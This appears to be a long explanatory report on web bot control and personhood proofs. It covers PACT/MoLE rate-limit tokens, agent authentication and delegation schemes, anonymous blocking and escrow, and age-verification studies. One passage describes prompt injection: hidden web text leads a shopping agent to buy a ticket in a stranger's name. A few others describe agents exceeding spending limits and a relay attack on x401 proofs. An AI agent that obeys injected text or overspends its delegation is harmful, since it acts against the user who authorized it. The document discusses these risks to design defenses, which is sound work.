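Mozilla, Cloudflare and several partners think most sites don't need to know whether a person is behind a request, which is what World and the Clear Human Web try to establish. Bots do harm by volume. Mozilla's examples are comment spam, floods of requests that knock a server offline, and credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen passwords on huge numbers of accounts. If a site could verify that each visitor was below a limit it had set, say 100 pages an hour, it wouldn't need to check whether a person or a program was making the requests.

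A rate limit needs much weaker evidence than a vote does. A phone number or a paid subscription is enough, and it doesn't matter much if one reader has three of them. But in a vote, someone could buy 400 subscriptions at $5 a month and cast 400 votes for $2,000. Porcelli objects that such signals cost an attacker no more than they cost a user. Mozilla relies on the same fact, because an honest user pays once while a bot operator has to keep paying. Who is right depends on how much the attacker gains from each extra identity.

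### When the manufacturer vouches

Devices are scarce, and almost every visitor already has one. Manufacturers build secret keys and protected code into phones and computers, which let the device sign a statement about the software it is running. This is called device attestation, and it lets a site distinguish a real phone from one of 10,000 copies of a program in a data center.

Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues at Google, Fastly, Apple and Cloudflare proposed tokens that let a service limit access without tracking its clients, in *Private Access Tokens* (2021). Apple deployed Private Access Tokens across its products in 2022, using device attestation to decide who gets them. Each device receives a limited batch of Privacy Pass tokens. Mozilla approves of the limited batches and says they have shown that rate limits work.

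Google's Web Environment Integrity, which the company abandoned in 2023, would have let sites verify a visitor's browser as well as the operating system and device. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control both to the attester, which would have decided which devices and operating systems to approve, and to each site, which would then have decided which software to accept. If banks and shops had admitted only the four most popular browsers, a new browser couldn't have opened their pages, and few people would have switched to it, however good it was.

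Private Access Tokens are subtler, but a site that accepts one still relies on Apple's rules about acceptable software. The system is also hard to extend to other kinds of evidence, because it needs one party to check the scarce resource and another to issue the tokens, and the two could track users if they colluded. On the open web, one company could do both.

### How PACT works

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) keep the rate limit but don't require approved hardware. Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*, reported the announcement by Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft on June 22, 2026. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) adds Shopify to the list of partners. The protocols underneath are called MoLE, and Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements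 (MoLE) Architecture*, divide them into three exchanges:

1. An Anchor is a site or company that has some reason to trust a visitor, such as an account in good standing. It gives the visitor's browser a few Endorsements, which are single-use tokens.
2. A Moderator sets and enforces the rate limit for a site. The browser gives it one Endorsement and receives a Credential with a starting balance.
3. When the visitor opens a page, the browser presents the Credential. The Moderator learns only whether the balance is high enough, and returns a replacement whose balance it can raise or lower.

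The Moderator may be the site itself or a service that many sites share. Endorsements have to pass between unrelated companies, so PACT keeps the record of a visitor's behavior in a separate Credential that only one Moderator uses. A site can name only one Moderator, because if it could ask for Credentials from 30, the combination a browser held might identify its owner.

A visitor without a suitable Endorsement can still solve a CAPTCHA or log in to get a Credential. Mozilla says this leaves such visitors no worse off than today. But it also says CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots, so logging in may be the real alternative on many sites.

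### Hiding which Anchor vouched

If Mara's browser named the Anchor that vouched for her, the news site would learn where she has an account. That would reveal a little about her if the Anchor is a VPN provider and much more if it is a dating site. A full list of her Anchors could be unusual enough to identify her. Existing uses of Privacy Pass, such as Kagi's private search, largely avoid this problem because a few parties agree in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

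In PACT, the Moderator instead publishes a list of the Anchors it trusts, and the browser proves that one of them signed its Endorsement but doesn't reveal which one. Mozilla calls this issuer blinding. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) does this with an OR proof. The standard OR proof builds on Schnorr's proof, and as explained earlier, anyone can fake the record of a Schnorr proof by choosing the challenge in advance.

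Suppose the Moderator trusts three Anchors and the challenge is 9. Mara has an Endorsement from only one of them. Her browser fakes proofs for the other two, choosing 1 and 5 as their challenges. The three challenges must add up to 9, so the third has to be 3. The browser can't choose that number freely, and can answer it only because it has a real Endorsement. The Moderator sees three valid proofs and can't tell which one uses the real Endorsement.

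The proof also depends on the Moderator's request, so a dishonest Moderator can't use it elsewhere the way a dishonest site could use a stored Privacy Pass token.

Mara is hidden only among the customers of the Anchors on the list, so a list with one Anchor reveals who vouched for her. A Moderator could also list one real Anchor and 99 invented ones, with the same result. Schlesinger and colleagues require that browsers have some way to detect this, but they haven't specified one yet.

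### A balance that the site can change but not see

Once a server has handed out ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, it can't easily cancel one person's without cancelling everyone's. Yun and Wood specify credentials that can be used a fixed number of times. Anonymous Credit Tokens, the most capable of three Credential types in the MoLE draft, contain a number that the Moderator can change without seeing it.

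A simplified example again uses remainders after division by 23. The browser hides the balance by raising 2 to the power of the balance, raising 3 to the power of a random number, and multiplying the results. If Mara's balance is 5 and her random number is 4, she gets 16. A balance of 7 and a random number of 1 also give 16, so the result doesn't reveal the balance.

To reward her, the Moderator multiplies 16 by 2, which leaves 9. This is the value for a balance of 6 with the same random number, so the Moderator has added 1 to her balance without learning what the balance is.

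The browser also has to prove in zero knowledge that the hidden balance comes from a valid Credential and is high enough. It reveals that Credential's serial number so that nobody can use the Credential again. The Moderator then signs the changed balance into a new Credential, whose serial number it can't see. It can cut the visitor off by refusing to return a new Credential.

A dishonest Moderator could still use the balance to recognize a visitor. It might give Mara a starting balance of 4,817, which nobody else has, then keep subtracting 1 until her browser fails the test. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore want browsers to limit how many tests they answer in one session.

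### One VPN subscriber

Suppose Mara pays for a VPN, so sites see a network address she shares with many other customers. Some sites block such addresses. Her VPN provider is an Anchor and gives her browser two Endorsements. A news site and a forum share a Moderator, which starts every visitor with a balance of 5 and requires 3 to read pages and 8 to post.

On her first visit to the news site, her browser exchanges one Endorsement for a Credential and proves that the Credential's balance is at least 3. The site lets her in without learning who she is or that her VPN provider vouched for her. If the browser presents the Credential immediately after receiving it, the Moderator can guess from the timing that the two events are linked, but it doesn't have this clue on later visits.

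Three uneventful visits raise her balance to 8, so she can now post on the forum even if she has never been there. The forum learns that she meets the requirement, but not that she earned her balance at the news site.

Then a program on her laptop starts posting advertisements on the forum. The forum detects the burst and asks for her Credential again. The Moderator takes 6 off the balance, leaving 2. The next morning the news site turns her away too. The Moderator can't tell that she is the visitor it penalized on the forum.

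Mara still has one Endorsement, so she can get another Credential and start again at 5. An abuser who can make X requests before losing a Credential and has E Endorsements can make X × E requests in total. With 50 requests per Credential and two Endorsements, that is 100. Anchors therefore have to ration Endorsements, and the theft of an Anchor's signing key would be serious because the thief could make unlimited Endorsements.

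The forum also has to catch the abuse while it is still interacting with her browser. If its staff find the advertisements a week later, they can delete the posts but can't connect them to the Credential she now holds. With a per-site pseudonym, they could have banned her for the rest of the epoch.

### The weakest Anchor sets the starting balance

Issuer blinding has a drawback, which Mozilla acknowledges. Because blinding hides which Anchor vouched for Mara, the Moderator can't give her a higher starting balance for paying for a VPN. Everyone has to start with the same access, and Mozilla says that in practice this means setting it for the weakest Anchor.

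The MoLE draft lets an Anchor endorse people for solving a CAPTCHA. If the Anchor didn't limit its Endorsements in some other way, 100,000 of them would cost an attacker between $10 and $500 at the prices Ousat and colleagues found for solving services. If each new Credential allowed 20 pages, the attacker could copy 2 million pages. The Moderator could drop the Anchor, which would shut out honest visitors who have no other Anchor, or it could lower the starting balance for everyone.

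Good behavior can raise the balance later, so the drawback mainly affects first visits. But people using VPNs or private windows currently have the most trouble on first visits, and PACT's main purpose is to reduce that trouble.

A Moderator also needs to find out which Anchors are letting abusers in, without learning who vouched for any one visitor. Mozilla suggests Prio, a system for adding up private data. If three visitors have misbehaved and two of them had Endorsements from the VPN provider, their browsers report 1, 1 and 0 for that provider. Each browser splits its number into two random-looking shares, as World did with iris codes, and sends them to different servers. The shares might be 7 and 5, 4 and 8, and 9 and 2, where dividing each pair's sum by 11 leaves the browser's number as the remainder. Each server adds up its shares and takes the remainder in the same way, which gives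 9 and 4. These add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 2, the number of abusers the VPN provider endorsed.

The Moderator could then drop an Anchor with a bad score. But the architecture draft only has a note listing what to discuss about this feedback, so it doesn't explain how to stop an abuser's browser from blaming the wrong Anchor.

### One code for every site

MoLE uses a code to stop anyone from redeeming the same Endorsement twice. Porcelli's objection that this code leaves out the site's name applies to only one of the draft's two methods for proving an Endorsement. That method uses Longfellow to accept existing documents, such as mobile driver's licenses, and each document produces one code per epoch. If Mara used her license to get Credentials from two Moderators in March, both would receive the same code and could tell they had the same holder. With the other method, the OR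 proof, her browser chooses a separate code for each Endorsement, so two Endorsements don't share a code. The confusion is partly due to a general passage in the draft that describes the code as if both methods worked like Longfellow.

Even with a license, the harm is more limited than Porcelli's objection suggests. A Moderator sees the code only when it issues a Credential, and it can't link later visits to that moment. One Credential may also work at hundreds of sites. Still, two Moderators shouldn't be able to match their users at all, and adding the Moderator's name to the formula would prevent this. The draft describes its Longfellow circuit as a candidate that needs refining, so it can still be changed.

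### Would the big account providers become gatekeepers?

Critics of PACT fear that it would give a few large companies the power that Mozilla doesn't want device manufacturers to have. A large share of internet users have Google or Microsoft accounts, so a Moderator could cover most visitors with a handful of Anchors. As more visitors arrived with Credentials, sites would have less reason to accept visitors without them. A token introduced as a way to skip CAPTCHAs could become a requirement even if nobody planned it.

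The designers reply that PACT lets any site act as an Anchor and lets each Moderator choose which Anchors to trust. A small VPN company that wants to become an Anchor has to persuade Moderators, but it doesn't need a dominant company's permission. In Privacy Pass, companies that check visitors have to agree on a shared issuer to hide which of them did the checking, and a company with strict checks gains little by sharing an issuer with one whose checks are lax. Schlesinger and colleagues add that Moderators can risk trying less reliable Anchors because they can quickly restrict a Credential that someone abuses.

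This answers the objection that PACT would require a few gatekeepers, but PACT could still encourage them. The same draft advises Moderators to cover as many honest users as possible while minimizing the number of Endorsements each user can hold. Someone with accounts at ten Anchors can start again ten times. A Moderator would therefore be better off accepting a few big Anchors than many small ones with overlapping customers, even though a longer list would reveal less about each visitor. Mozilla itself warns that sites without good information about Anchors would choose cautiously and could create new gatekeepers. The scoring system meant to provide that information is one of the least developed parts of the design.

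Browser makers would have influence too. The draft allows them to hold back an Anchor's Endorsements until enough people have them. This keeps a small Anchor's first dozen customers from standing out, but it also makes it harder for the Anchor to get started. Moderators have their own reasons to grow, as Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge. A large Moderator sees more behavior, and sharing one limit across many sites reduces the total abuse an attacker can commit. Mozilla replies that each site can still change its Moderator.

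PACT would leave people freer to choose their software than Web Environment Integrity would have. A new browser could implement the protocol and use Endorsements from any willing Anchor. But each Anchor can set its own conditions, so a phone maker acting as an Anchor could endorse only devices that run approved software. Device attestation would then return as one option among several, and would become a requirement only if Moderators stopped accepting the others.

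### Unfinished standards

The design took shape at a workshop that Cloudflare hosted in London in early May 2026. Schlesinger (2026), of Google, reported that the participants' top priority was to let a check passed on one site count on others. They included AI agents in the browser in this use case and planned to seek wider feedback at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna.

On July 6, Schlesinger of Google, Jackson of Mozilla and Meunier of Cloudflare published drafts on the architecture and the protocols. A third draft, *MoLE HTTP Transport* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), defines how browsers and servers exchange the messages. The IETF has created a mailing list for the work, but the list doesn't belong to a working group. The IETF has not adopted the drafts, and Porcelli still listed them as individual proposals at the end of October.

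The protocols draft depends on an unfinished cryptography document, has no settled rules for changing keys, and doesn't yet specify how the charges and refunds in Anonymous Credit Tokens should produce the rewards and penalties that Moderators want. The draft says that later versions may remove some protocols and add others. Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis, and wants the W3C, which sets standards for web browsers, to define the browser interface.

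The architecture draft aims to keep people's visits unlinkable even if someone records them today and later obtains a quantum computer. It doesn't yet aim to stop such a computer from forging Endorsements or Credentials. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) discussed the quantum threat to such privacy protocols in November. The July drafts expire on January 7, 2027, unless new versions replace them first.

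## Certifying an AI agent and the person behind it

PACT would admit an AI agent in Mara's browser on the same terms as Mara, so a site's operator might never know which of them was visiting. Other proposals would require an agent to identify itself as an agent and show who authorized it, while people browsing for themselves would not have to prove anything.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, want websites to be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted the action. Agents now often log in as the user. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. The site's log looks the same whether the user or the agent cancelled a booking, so nobody can settle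 a later dispute over who did it. If the agent identified itself, the log would record both the agent and the user. The agent could also get past defenses that now block useful agents along with harmful ones.

The weakness is that software sent to abuse a site gains nothing by declaring itself, so after the site admits the declared agents, the rest of its traffic still mixes people with undeclared programs. A site that has to keep those programs out must test all of that traffic. The promise to leave people alone therefore holds only for sites that can tolerate some undeclared bots. For spaces meant only for humans, South and colleagues would add personhood credentials.

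### Three tokens and a train ticket

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons and the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. Their design uses three signed tokens:

- The user's ID token is the ordinary login token, in which an identity provider such as Google vouches for the user.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
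- The delegation token, which the user signs, joins the other two. It contains a reference to each, such as a hash, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It also states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.

Suppose Mara wants her agent to buy a train ticket for under €100 today.

1. She logs in to her identity provider and registers the agent there. The company that supplies the agent could do this for her in the background.
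2. She signs a delegation token for one ticket from Prague to Vienna, under €100, valid until midnight.
3. The agent finds a ticket for €84 and sends the railway its order with the three tokens.
4. The railway checks the signatures, compares the price and the time with Mara's limits, and sells the ticket. It would refuse a €120 ticket, or the same order tomorrow.

Each party learns something different:

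- The seller learns that the buyer is an AI agent, which agent it is, and which user it acts for. It also learns Mara's limit, so a railway that sets prices individually could offer her a ticket for €99.
- The identity provider knows Mara and the agents she has registered. Because it takes part in the authentication, it can also learn that her agent dealt with the railway, and when. It doesn't need to learn the route.
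- The agent's operator learns almost everything if the agent runs on its servers, including Mara's instructions and the trains she turned down. If she runs the agent and its model on her own computer, the operator need not learn anything.

South and colleagues acknowledge that the identity provider could track an agent across services and build a profile. Giving each service a different pseudonym for Mara would stop the services from matching their records, but the provider would still know every pseudonym because it assigns them. South and colleagues consider credentials that the agent shows without involving a provider more private. Sellers can still link these credentials if they carry ordinary signatures, as with Mara's driver's license.

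The agent could also exceed its spending limit. Two railways could each receive the same token and each sell the agent an €84 ticket, unless the token names one seller or somebody counts the purchases. South proposes credentials that allow only a fixed number of operations, which also requires somebody to keep count. A careless seller might not check the limit. South and colleagues would rather leave Mara's card details with a booking service that enforces a limit than put the card number in the agent's instructions.

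### Signing for the operator

Web Bot Auth has the more modest aim of letting a site recognize a returning bot. Sites now identify bots by network address and by the name a program gives itself. But any program can give a false name, and unrelated customers of a cloud company may use the same addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft from an IETF working group, proposes signatures instead.

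The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, say agent.example, and the agent signs its requests with a matching private key. Each request includes the signature, its expiry time, and the address of the keys. The railway's server fetches the keys, stores them for later requests, and checks the signature. Sites identify the operator by the address, so they will still recognize it if it changes its keys.

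All of an operator's customers can share this identity. The railway learns that the order came from agent.example but not that it came from Mara. This is deliberate, because a key for each person would make people easy to track. Meunier and Major leave user authentication and delegation out of the protocol. The railway therefore can't use the signature to ban one customer. It has to ask the operator for help or ban everyone who uses that operator's agents.

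A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. It doesn't show that the operator is honest or that anybody authorized the purchase. An operator whose address gets blocked can set up another, so the scheme suits lists of welcome bots better than lists of banned ones. The minimum signature covers the site but not the particular page or order. Anyone who captured it could attach it to a different order at the same railway until it expired, and the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Agents can prevent this reuse by signing more of the request.

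Meunier and Major say that a site can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a human or a bot, and that their protocol gives sites no reason to treat such requests differently. Sites may still do so, and South foresees a "two-tiered web" in which sites admit identified agents and restrict anonymous ones. The restrictions will also affect people as long as sites can't distinguish people from anonymous agents.

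### Asking for the person behind the agent

x401, which the identity company Proof launched in June 2026, lets a site ask about the user as well. When an agent requests a page, the server replies by describing the credentials it requires. The agent gets a proof, often from the user's wallet, and repeats the request with the proof attached (Buchner, 2026, *Introducing x401*).

*x401*, by Buchner and Louie, lists personhood, country of residence and membership among the things a site could ask for, so the protocol could carry proof that a person is behind the agent without naming them. But in Proof's own model, according to Buchner, the credential names the human as principal and sets out what the agent may do, and the agent has no independent identity. Proof's *Verified identity for every AI agent* promises a signed record linking every transaction to a human whose identity has been checked.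 A railway that used this for every ticket would collect a record of who travels, as evidence for disputes that would arise over few of those tickets.

The specification for Proof's *x401* guarantees less than the launch post suggests. Version 0.1.0 required the wallet's proof to be tied to the agent. Version 0.2.0 makes this optional and treats evidence of delegation as an addition to the basic proof. The basic proof shows that someone with the right credential responded to the site's request, but not that this person authorized the agent.

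A fraudster could exploit the difference. His bot orders a ticket and receives the railway's request for proof. If the railway hasn't signed the request, he can display it on a fake prize page, wait for Mara to approve it, and send her proof to the railway as his own. Proof recommends signed requests, which a wallet will answer only on web pages that the railway has approved in advance. That protection doesn't apply if the agent relays the request to a remote service instead of a browser.

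Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, reported in March that World's AgentKit lets people with a verified World ID delegate that identity to agents. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*, a user connects her proof of human through an interface called ToolRouter, generates an API key (a secret that a program sends to identify itself), and links a supported agent such as Claude Code or Codex. A site can then confirm that a unique human is behind the agent without needing that person's name.

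This could stop someone from presenting 400 agents as 400 customers. Web Bot Auth and agent-ID tokens can't do that by themselves, because anyone can run many copies of an agent. Only people World has verified can use it, nearly 18 million by World's own count, as reported in The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Having a human behind it also doesn't authorize an agent to make a particular purchase. If Mara's agent misunderstood her and ordered a €300 ticket, the proof of a unique human would be just as valid, so the railway would still need her delegation.

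### Agents that delegate to other agents

Mara's agent might pass the job of buying the ticket to a second agent that specializes in travel, which might use a third agent to make the payment. The railway would then receive an order from a program Mara has never heard of.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and found no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four steps down such a chain, which human had authorized which agent to do what. OAuth handles the first step well, since a token can name both Mara and her agent, but it has no standard way to carry the whole chain. They rated only two standards ready for production, both for identifying software running in data centers, and neither covers authorization. Companies' practice is further behind. In a survey the paper cites, 45.6% of organizations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 24.4%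 could fully see how their agents communicated with each other.

An agent should never pass on more authority than it received. South describes two ways to enforce this. The agent can ask a central server for a narrower token, which makes permissions easy to cancel but adds a delay. Or the agent can narrow its token on its own, using a format such as a macaroon.

A macaroon is a token that ends with a code, which the issuer computes from its secret key and the token's text. To add the restriction "no more than €90", Mara's agent uses the old code as the key for computing a new one, then passes on only the new code. The travel agent can add restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove one because it would need the earlier code. The issuer knows the original key, so it can check the final code by recomputing the whole sequence.

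If Mara changes her mind, however, tokens that agents have already narrowed and passed on aren't cancelled immediately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that cancels single links in a network of delegations. If Mara and a colleague had both authorized the travel agent, she could cancel her link and the agent would keep the access it had through him. Sellers also need a common vocabulary. Unless the railway's software recognizes "rail booking" as part of "travel", it can't determine whether an agent has narrowed its authority or widened it.

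None of these tokens shows why an agent is acting. Hidden text on a web page could trick Mara's agent into buying a €95 ticket in a stranger's name, an attack called prompt injection. Every signature would be valid and the price would be within her limit. More exact permissions reduce the damage. If the delegation had named the passenger, the railway could have refused the sale. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions SUDP, a system that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation.

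### An authorized buyer without a name

A railway that collects payment before the train leaves needs to know that someone eligible authorized the purchase, but it hardly needs to know that this person is Mara.

Two drafts from spring 2026 take very different approaches to identifying agents. IETF's *AAuth-Headers* (2026) lets a server ask an agent for only a pseudonym, in the form of a request signed with a key. This keeps Mara unnamed, but an abuser can create new keys for free. IETF's *AgentID Protocol* (2026), an individual proposal, requires a verifiable identity, citing anonymous agents that send spam or book fake appointments and can't be traced.

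South suggests anonymous credentials as a way to reconcile privacy with accountability. With an ordinary one, Mara would have to give her agent the credential's secret, and the agent could then do anything she can. Delegatable anonymous credentials avoid this. Melissa Chase and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed them in 2006, and Mira Belenkiy and colleagues published a more efficient construction in 2009. The train ticket would work like this:

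1. An issuer checks that Mara is a person and signs her public key.
2. Mara signs her agent's public key together with the limits (one train ticket, under €100, today).
3. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it holds the private key at the end of a chain of signatures that starts with the issuer. It discloses the limits but hides both signatures and both public keys.

The railway sees the issuer's public key, the number of links in the chain, the limits, and a proof made for this order. It can verify that someone the issuer accepted has authorized the purchase, but it can't tell who she is or whether her agent has visited before, even if it compares records with the issuer. The issuer takes no part in the sale, so unlike the identity provider, it doesn't learn about it. But a passenger name or a bank card would identify Mara to the railway, and an operator that runs her agent would still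 see everything.

Because uses of the delegation can't be linked, an agent that used it ten times would look like ten customers to the railway. The agent should therefore have to reveal a one-time code that belongs to the delegation, and sellers would need a shared list of used codes. The list wouldn't link Mara's purchases, because each of her delegations would have a different code.

The computation looks manageable. Frigo and shelat's proof for a mobile driver's license also covers two signatures, and a phone produced it in about 1.2 seconds. But someone would have to write and review a new circuit, and longer chains would take more work.

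No system from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine delegatable anonymous credentials with AI agents. South and colleagues suggest linking delegation to personhood credentials, but their design uses ordinary tokens. AgentKit comes closest in effect because it can be used to confirm a human's involvement without naming them, though Unchained describes an API key rather than a chain of hidden signatures. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe ERC-8126 in *Toward Web 4.0*. Under this proposed blockchain standard, agents register themselves and use zero-knowledge proofs for privacy. Only two of the 13 blockchain standards they found that deal directly with AI agents were final.

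Otsuka and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs hide a credential's contents but not when and where someone checks it. If many sellers used the same company to check proofs, that company could see a pattern of activity even without names.

### Blocking someone without learning who it is

Names matter most after something has gone wrong. South and colleagues explain that under the law of agency, a principal can be responsible for what an agent reasonably appeared to have authority to do, even if the principal never gave permission. They cite a case in which Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. How far these rules apply to autonomous agents is unsettled, but a seller who wants to rely on the rules has to know whom to sue. If the seller only wants the abuse to stop, it may be enough to block the person without learning their name.

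Peter Johnson, Apu Kapadia and colleagues published Nymble, a way to do this, in 2007. Some websites blocked everyone who used the anonymity network Tor because of a few vandals, and Nymble was meant to let them block only the vandals. It divides information about the user between two managers. One receives the user's network address and issues a pseudonym. The other receives the pseudonym and the name of the site the user wants to visit, and issues a series of tickets, one for each short period of the day.

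The second manager starts with a secret number for Mara and the railway. It hashes this number to get the next period's number, and repeats the step for each later period. A different hash turns each number into a ticket, so the tickets look unrelated. Suppose Mara's agent ties up seats with fake reservations at ten o'clock. The railway sends the ten o'clock ticket to the manager and gets back the secret number for the following period. The railway can then calculate her remaining tickets for that day and reject them. Her earlier visits stay unlinked because nobody can run the hash backward. She starts a new series the next day.

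When the forum banned Mara by her per-site pseudonym, it could already link everything she had done there that month. With Nymble, it could link her visits only after a complaint, and only those that came later. Network addresses are easy to change, so to use Nymble with agents, the managers would need to start from a personhood credential instead. All of Mara's agents would then draw on the same series of tickets, and she couldn't escape a block by switching agents.

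Blocking stops repeated abuse without revealing the user's name to the site, and a mistaken block does the user little harm if it is short. But the two managers could pool their records to learn which sites the user visits. The site also decides what counts as abuse, so it could block a customer for demanding a refund. Blocking doesn't compensate victims either, and a fraudster who has already stolen €50,000 won't mind losing access to the site for a day. If a malicious web page had hijacked Mara's agent, the block would punish her even though she was the victim.

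BLAC, which some of the same researchers also published in 2007, doesn't use the managers. Users prove in zero knowledge that they are not on the site's blacklist, but this takes more computation as the list gets longer.

### Names held in escrow

When larger losses are possible, a seller may want a way to recover the buyer's name. Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed identity escrow in 1998. The seller receives the buyer's identity in encrypted form, with a zero-knowledge proof that the identity matches the hidden credential. Only a trustee can decrypt it, and the trustee promises to do so only under a defined condition, such as a court order.

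A small example again uses remainders after division by 23. The trustee's private key is 5, and its public key is the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9. The enrollment records list Mara under the number 13. For her first purchase, her software picks a random number, 3, and sends the railway two values: 2³, which is 8, and 13 × 9³, which leaves 1. For the next purchase it picks 4 and sends 16 and 9. With large numbers, the railway couldn't tell that the two pairs hide the same identity. To decrypt the first pair, the trustee raises 8 to the power 5, which leaves 16, and divides 1 by 16. The result is 13, because 13 × 16 leaves 1.

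Escrow would let a company rent a car to an unnamed customer and still find her if she didn't return it. Customers who kept to the contract would stay unnamed. Victims could get their money back, which isn't possible with blocking. Escrow seems excessive for an €84 ticket that Mara has paid for in advance.

The main objection is that the mathematics doesn't enforce the need for court approval, so anyone who has the trustee's key can open the record of every purchase, including old ones, without it. A thief could do this secretly, and a government could change the law to require it. Splitting the key among five trustees, any three of whom can open a record, protects against one dishonest trustee but not against a law that binds all five. If the sellers and enough trustees worked together, they could link Mara's purchases.

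Some conditions don't need a trustee. In 1988 David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed electronic coins that reveal their owner only if she spends one twice. Their method resembles Schnorr's proof with the random number fixed in advance. Suppose Mara is now registered under the number 7, and her delegation for one purchase contains the random number 5. The railway sends the challenge 3, and her agent answers 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. This reveals nothing about the 7 as long as the 5 stays secret. If the agent uses the delegation again and receives the challenge 4, it has to answer 5 + 4 × 7 = 33. The two answers differ by 7, so the railway can look up that number and identify Mara.

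This works only for misuse that a formula can define, such as buying too many tickets. Fraud and harassment still need someone to judge them. The formula also can't allow for accidents. If the agent lost its connection during a purchase and tried again with a new challenge, it could expose Mara even though she had done nothing wrong.

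## The case against a general proof of personhood

Someone can accept that the cryptography works and still object to needing it to read a newspaper, post on a forum or buy a book. On this view, a poll might reasonably require proof of personhood, and a bank might require a name, but no such proof should become a condition of ordinary internet use. Three arguments support this view. First, if proof is easy to provide, sites will demand it where they ask for nothing today. Second, a limit of one identity per person removes the protection of having several. Third, whoever sets the rules can later loosen them.

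Defenders answer that sites will check their visitors anyway. Without an anonymous way to do it, they say, sites will turn to identity documents and fingerprinting, which recognizes a device by its technical details.

### Why demand would grow

The argument from growing demand runs like this:

1. A site that considers a check weighs the trouble it would prevent against the visitors it would drive away.
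2. A proof that the browser supplies silently drives away very few visitors, and because it is anonymous, it also weakens the privacy objection to asking.
3. Almost every site has some trouble with bots, so almost every site would gain a little by asking.
4. Sites and legislators will therefore demand proof where nobody asks for it now, and people who can't or won't give it will lose access to things that used to be open.

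Suppose a recipe site has 10,000 readers a day. The site would never consider a passport check, because it would drive most of them away. A silent proof might shut out only the 50 who have no credential. If bots cost the site more than those 50 readers bring in, it will require the proof. It has no reason to consider what happens to those readers when thousands of other sites make the same calculation. Critics of PACT fear a similar drift from a convenience to a requirement.

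Online age checks are the nearest thing to a test of this argument, and their history supports the prediction that new tools change what the law can demand. *Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the US Supreme Court struck down a 1996 law that restricted indecent material online, finding "no effective way to determine the age of a user" in settings such as chat rooms. About 25 years later, legislators argued that the tools now existed. Louisiana passed the first state age-verification law in 2022, and by April 2026 there were 25 such laws, covering more than 40% of the US population. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, calling the check a "modest burden" on adults.

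The demand has also spread beyond pornography. *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID* (Arroyo, 2026) describes laws in the UK, Europe, Australia and the United States that stop children from opening social media accounts or require a parent's permission. A platform can't identify children without checking adults too. After Mississippi passed such a law, the social network Bluesky stopped offering its service there.

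The most direct evidence comes from *The eID Wallet still doesn't deserve your full trust* (2026), a statement by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. EDRi reports that many lawmakers want to ban young people from social media and enforce the ban by making the voluntary EU wallet mandatory, because they believe the wallet solves the privacy problems of other age checks.

But legislators required age checks without waiting for a cheap or anonymous tool, which supports the defenders, because withholding one would probably not have stopped these laws.

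### What the age checks collect

Minocha and colleagues studied what sites use in the meantime. In August 2025 they loaded the home pages of the million most popular websites from Texas and Georgia, which required age checks, and from New York, which did not. They wrote detectors for more than 60 age-check companies and compared the 780,391 sites that loaded from all three states.

The detectors found a provider on 1,650 sites in Georgia, 1,602 in Texas and 619 in New York. Yoti, a British company, appeared on more than 60% of those sites in Georgia and Texas. That concentration partly reflects counting websites instead of customers. Of Yoti's 991 sites in Georgia, 915 seem to belong to two operators of pornography sites.

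Compliance was low, with only about 14% of the sites that label themselves as adult showing a detectable check in Georgia or Texas. The real figure is probably higher, because the researchers checked 200 such sites by hand and found checks on 48 (24%), of which their detectors had caught only 32. Even at 24%, most adult sites would be ignoring the law or using checks that appear only later in a visit.

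Sites mostly checked ages where a law required it and did not check other visitors. *Papers, Please*, the Georgia Tech researchers' summary of their paper, cites the New York sites as evidence that checks spill over into states that don't require them, but the paper's details only weakly support this. The most common provider in New York was ID.me, which the researchers suspect was verifying identity for other purposes, and Yoti appeared on just 45 sites. A single round of measurements also can't show whether checks were spreading.

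That is only limited evidence that sites won't demand proof voluntarily. An age check drives visitors away from a pornography site and brings it nothing except compliance, whereas a check that kept out bots would benefit the site using it. Demand for proof of personhood could therefore grow without any law.

To find out what Yoti collects, Minocha and colleagues used its checks as ordinary visitors and took apart the code that it runs in the browser. At the start of a check, Yoti's page contacts two outside services to look up the visitor's network address and location. What happens next depends on the method:

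- To estimate age from a face, Yoti takes a photo and also collects the device's approximate memory, processor type, operating system version and connection speed. The researchers think that these details, with the network address, could probably identify the device.
- To check a document, Yoti receives photos of it and, if the site wants, a live photo to compare. For a US license it sends details such as name, birth date and document number to an association of motor vehicle agencies or, where a state doesn't allow that, to a data broker.
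- To check a credit card, Yoti uses the payment company Stripe. The bank sees a charge request from Yoti, and Stripe also received the name of the website that the visitor wanted to enter. Georgia Tech says that Yoti reports having fixed this leak, which the researchers have not confirmed.

All this still didn't make the check secure. With a browser extension, the researchers replaced the camera image with another selfie and passed.

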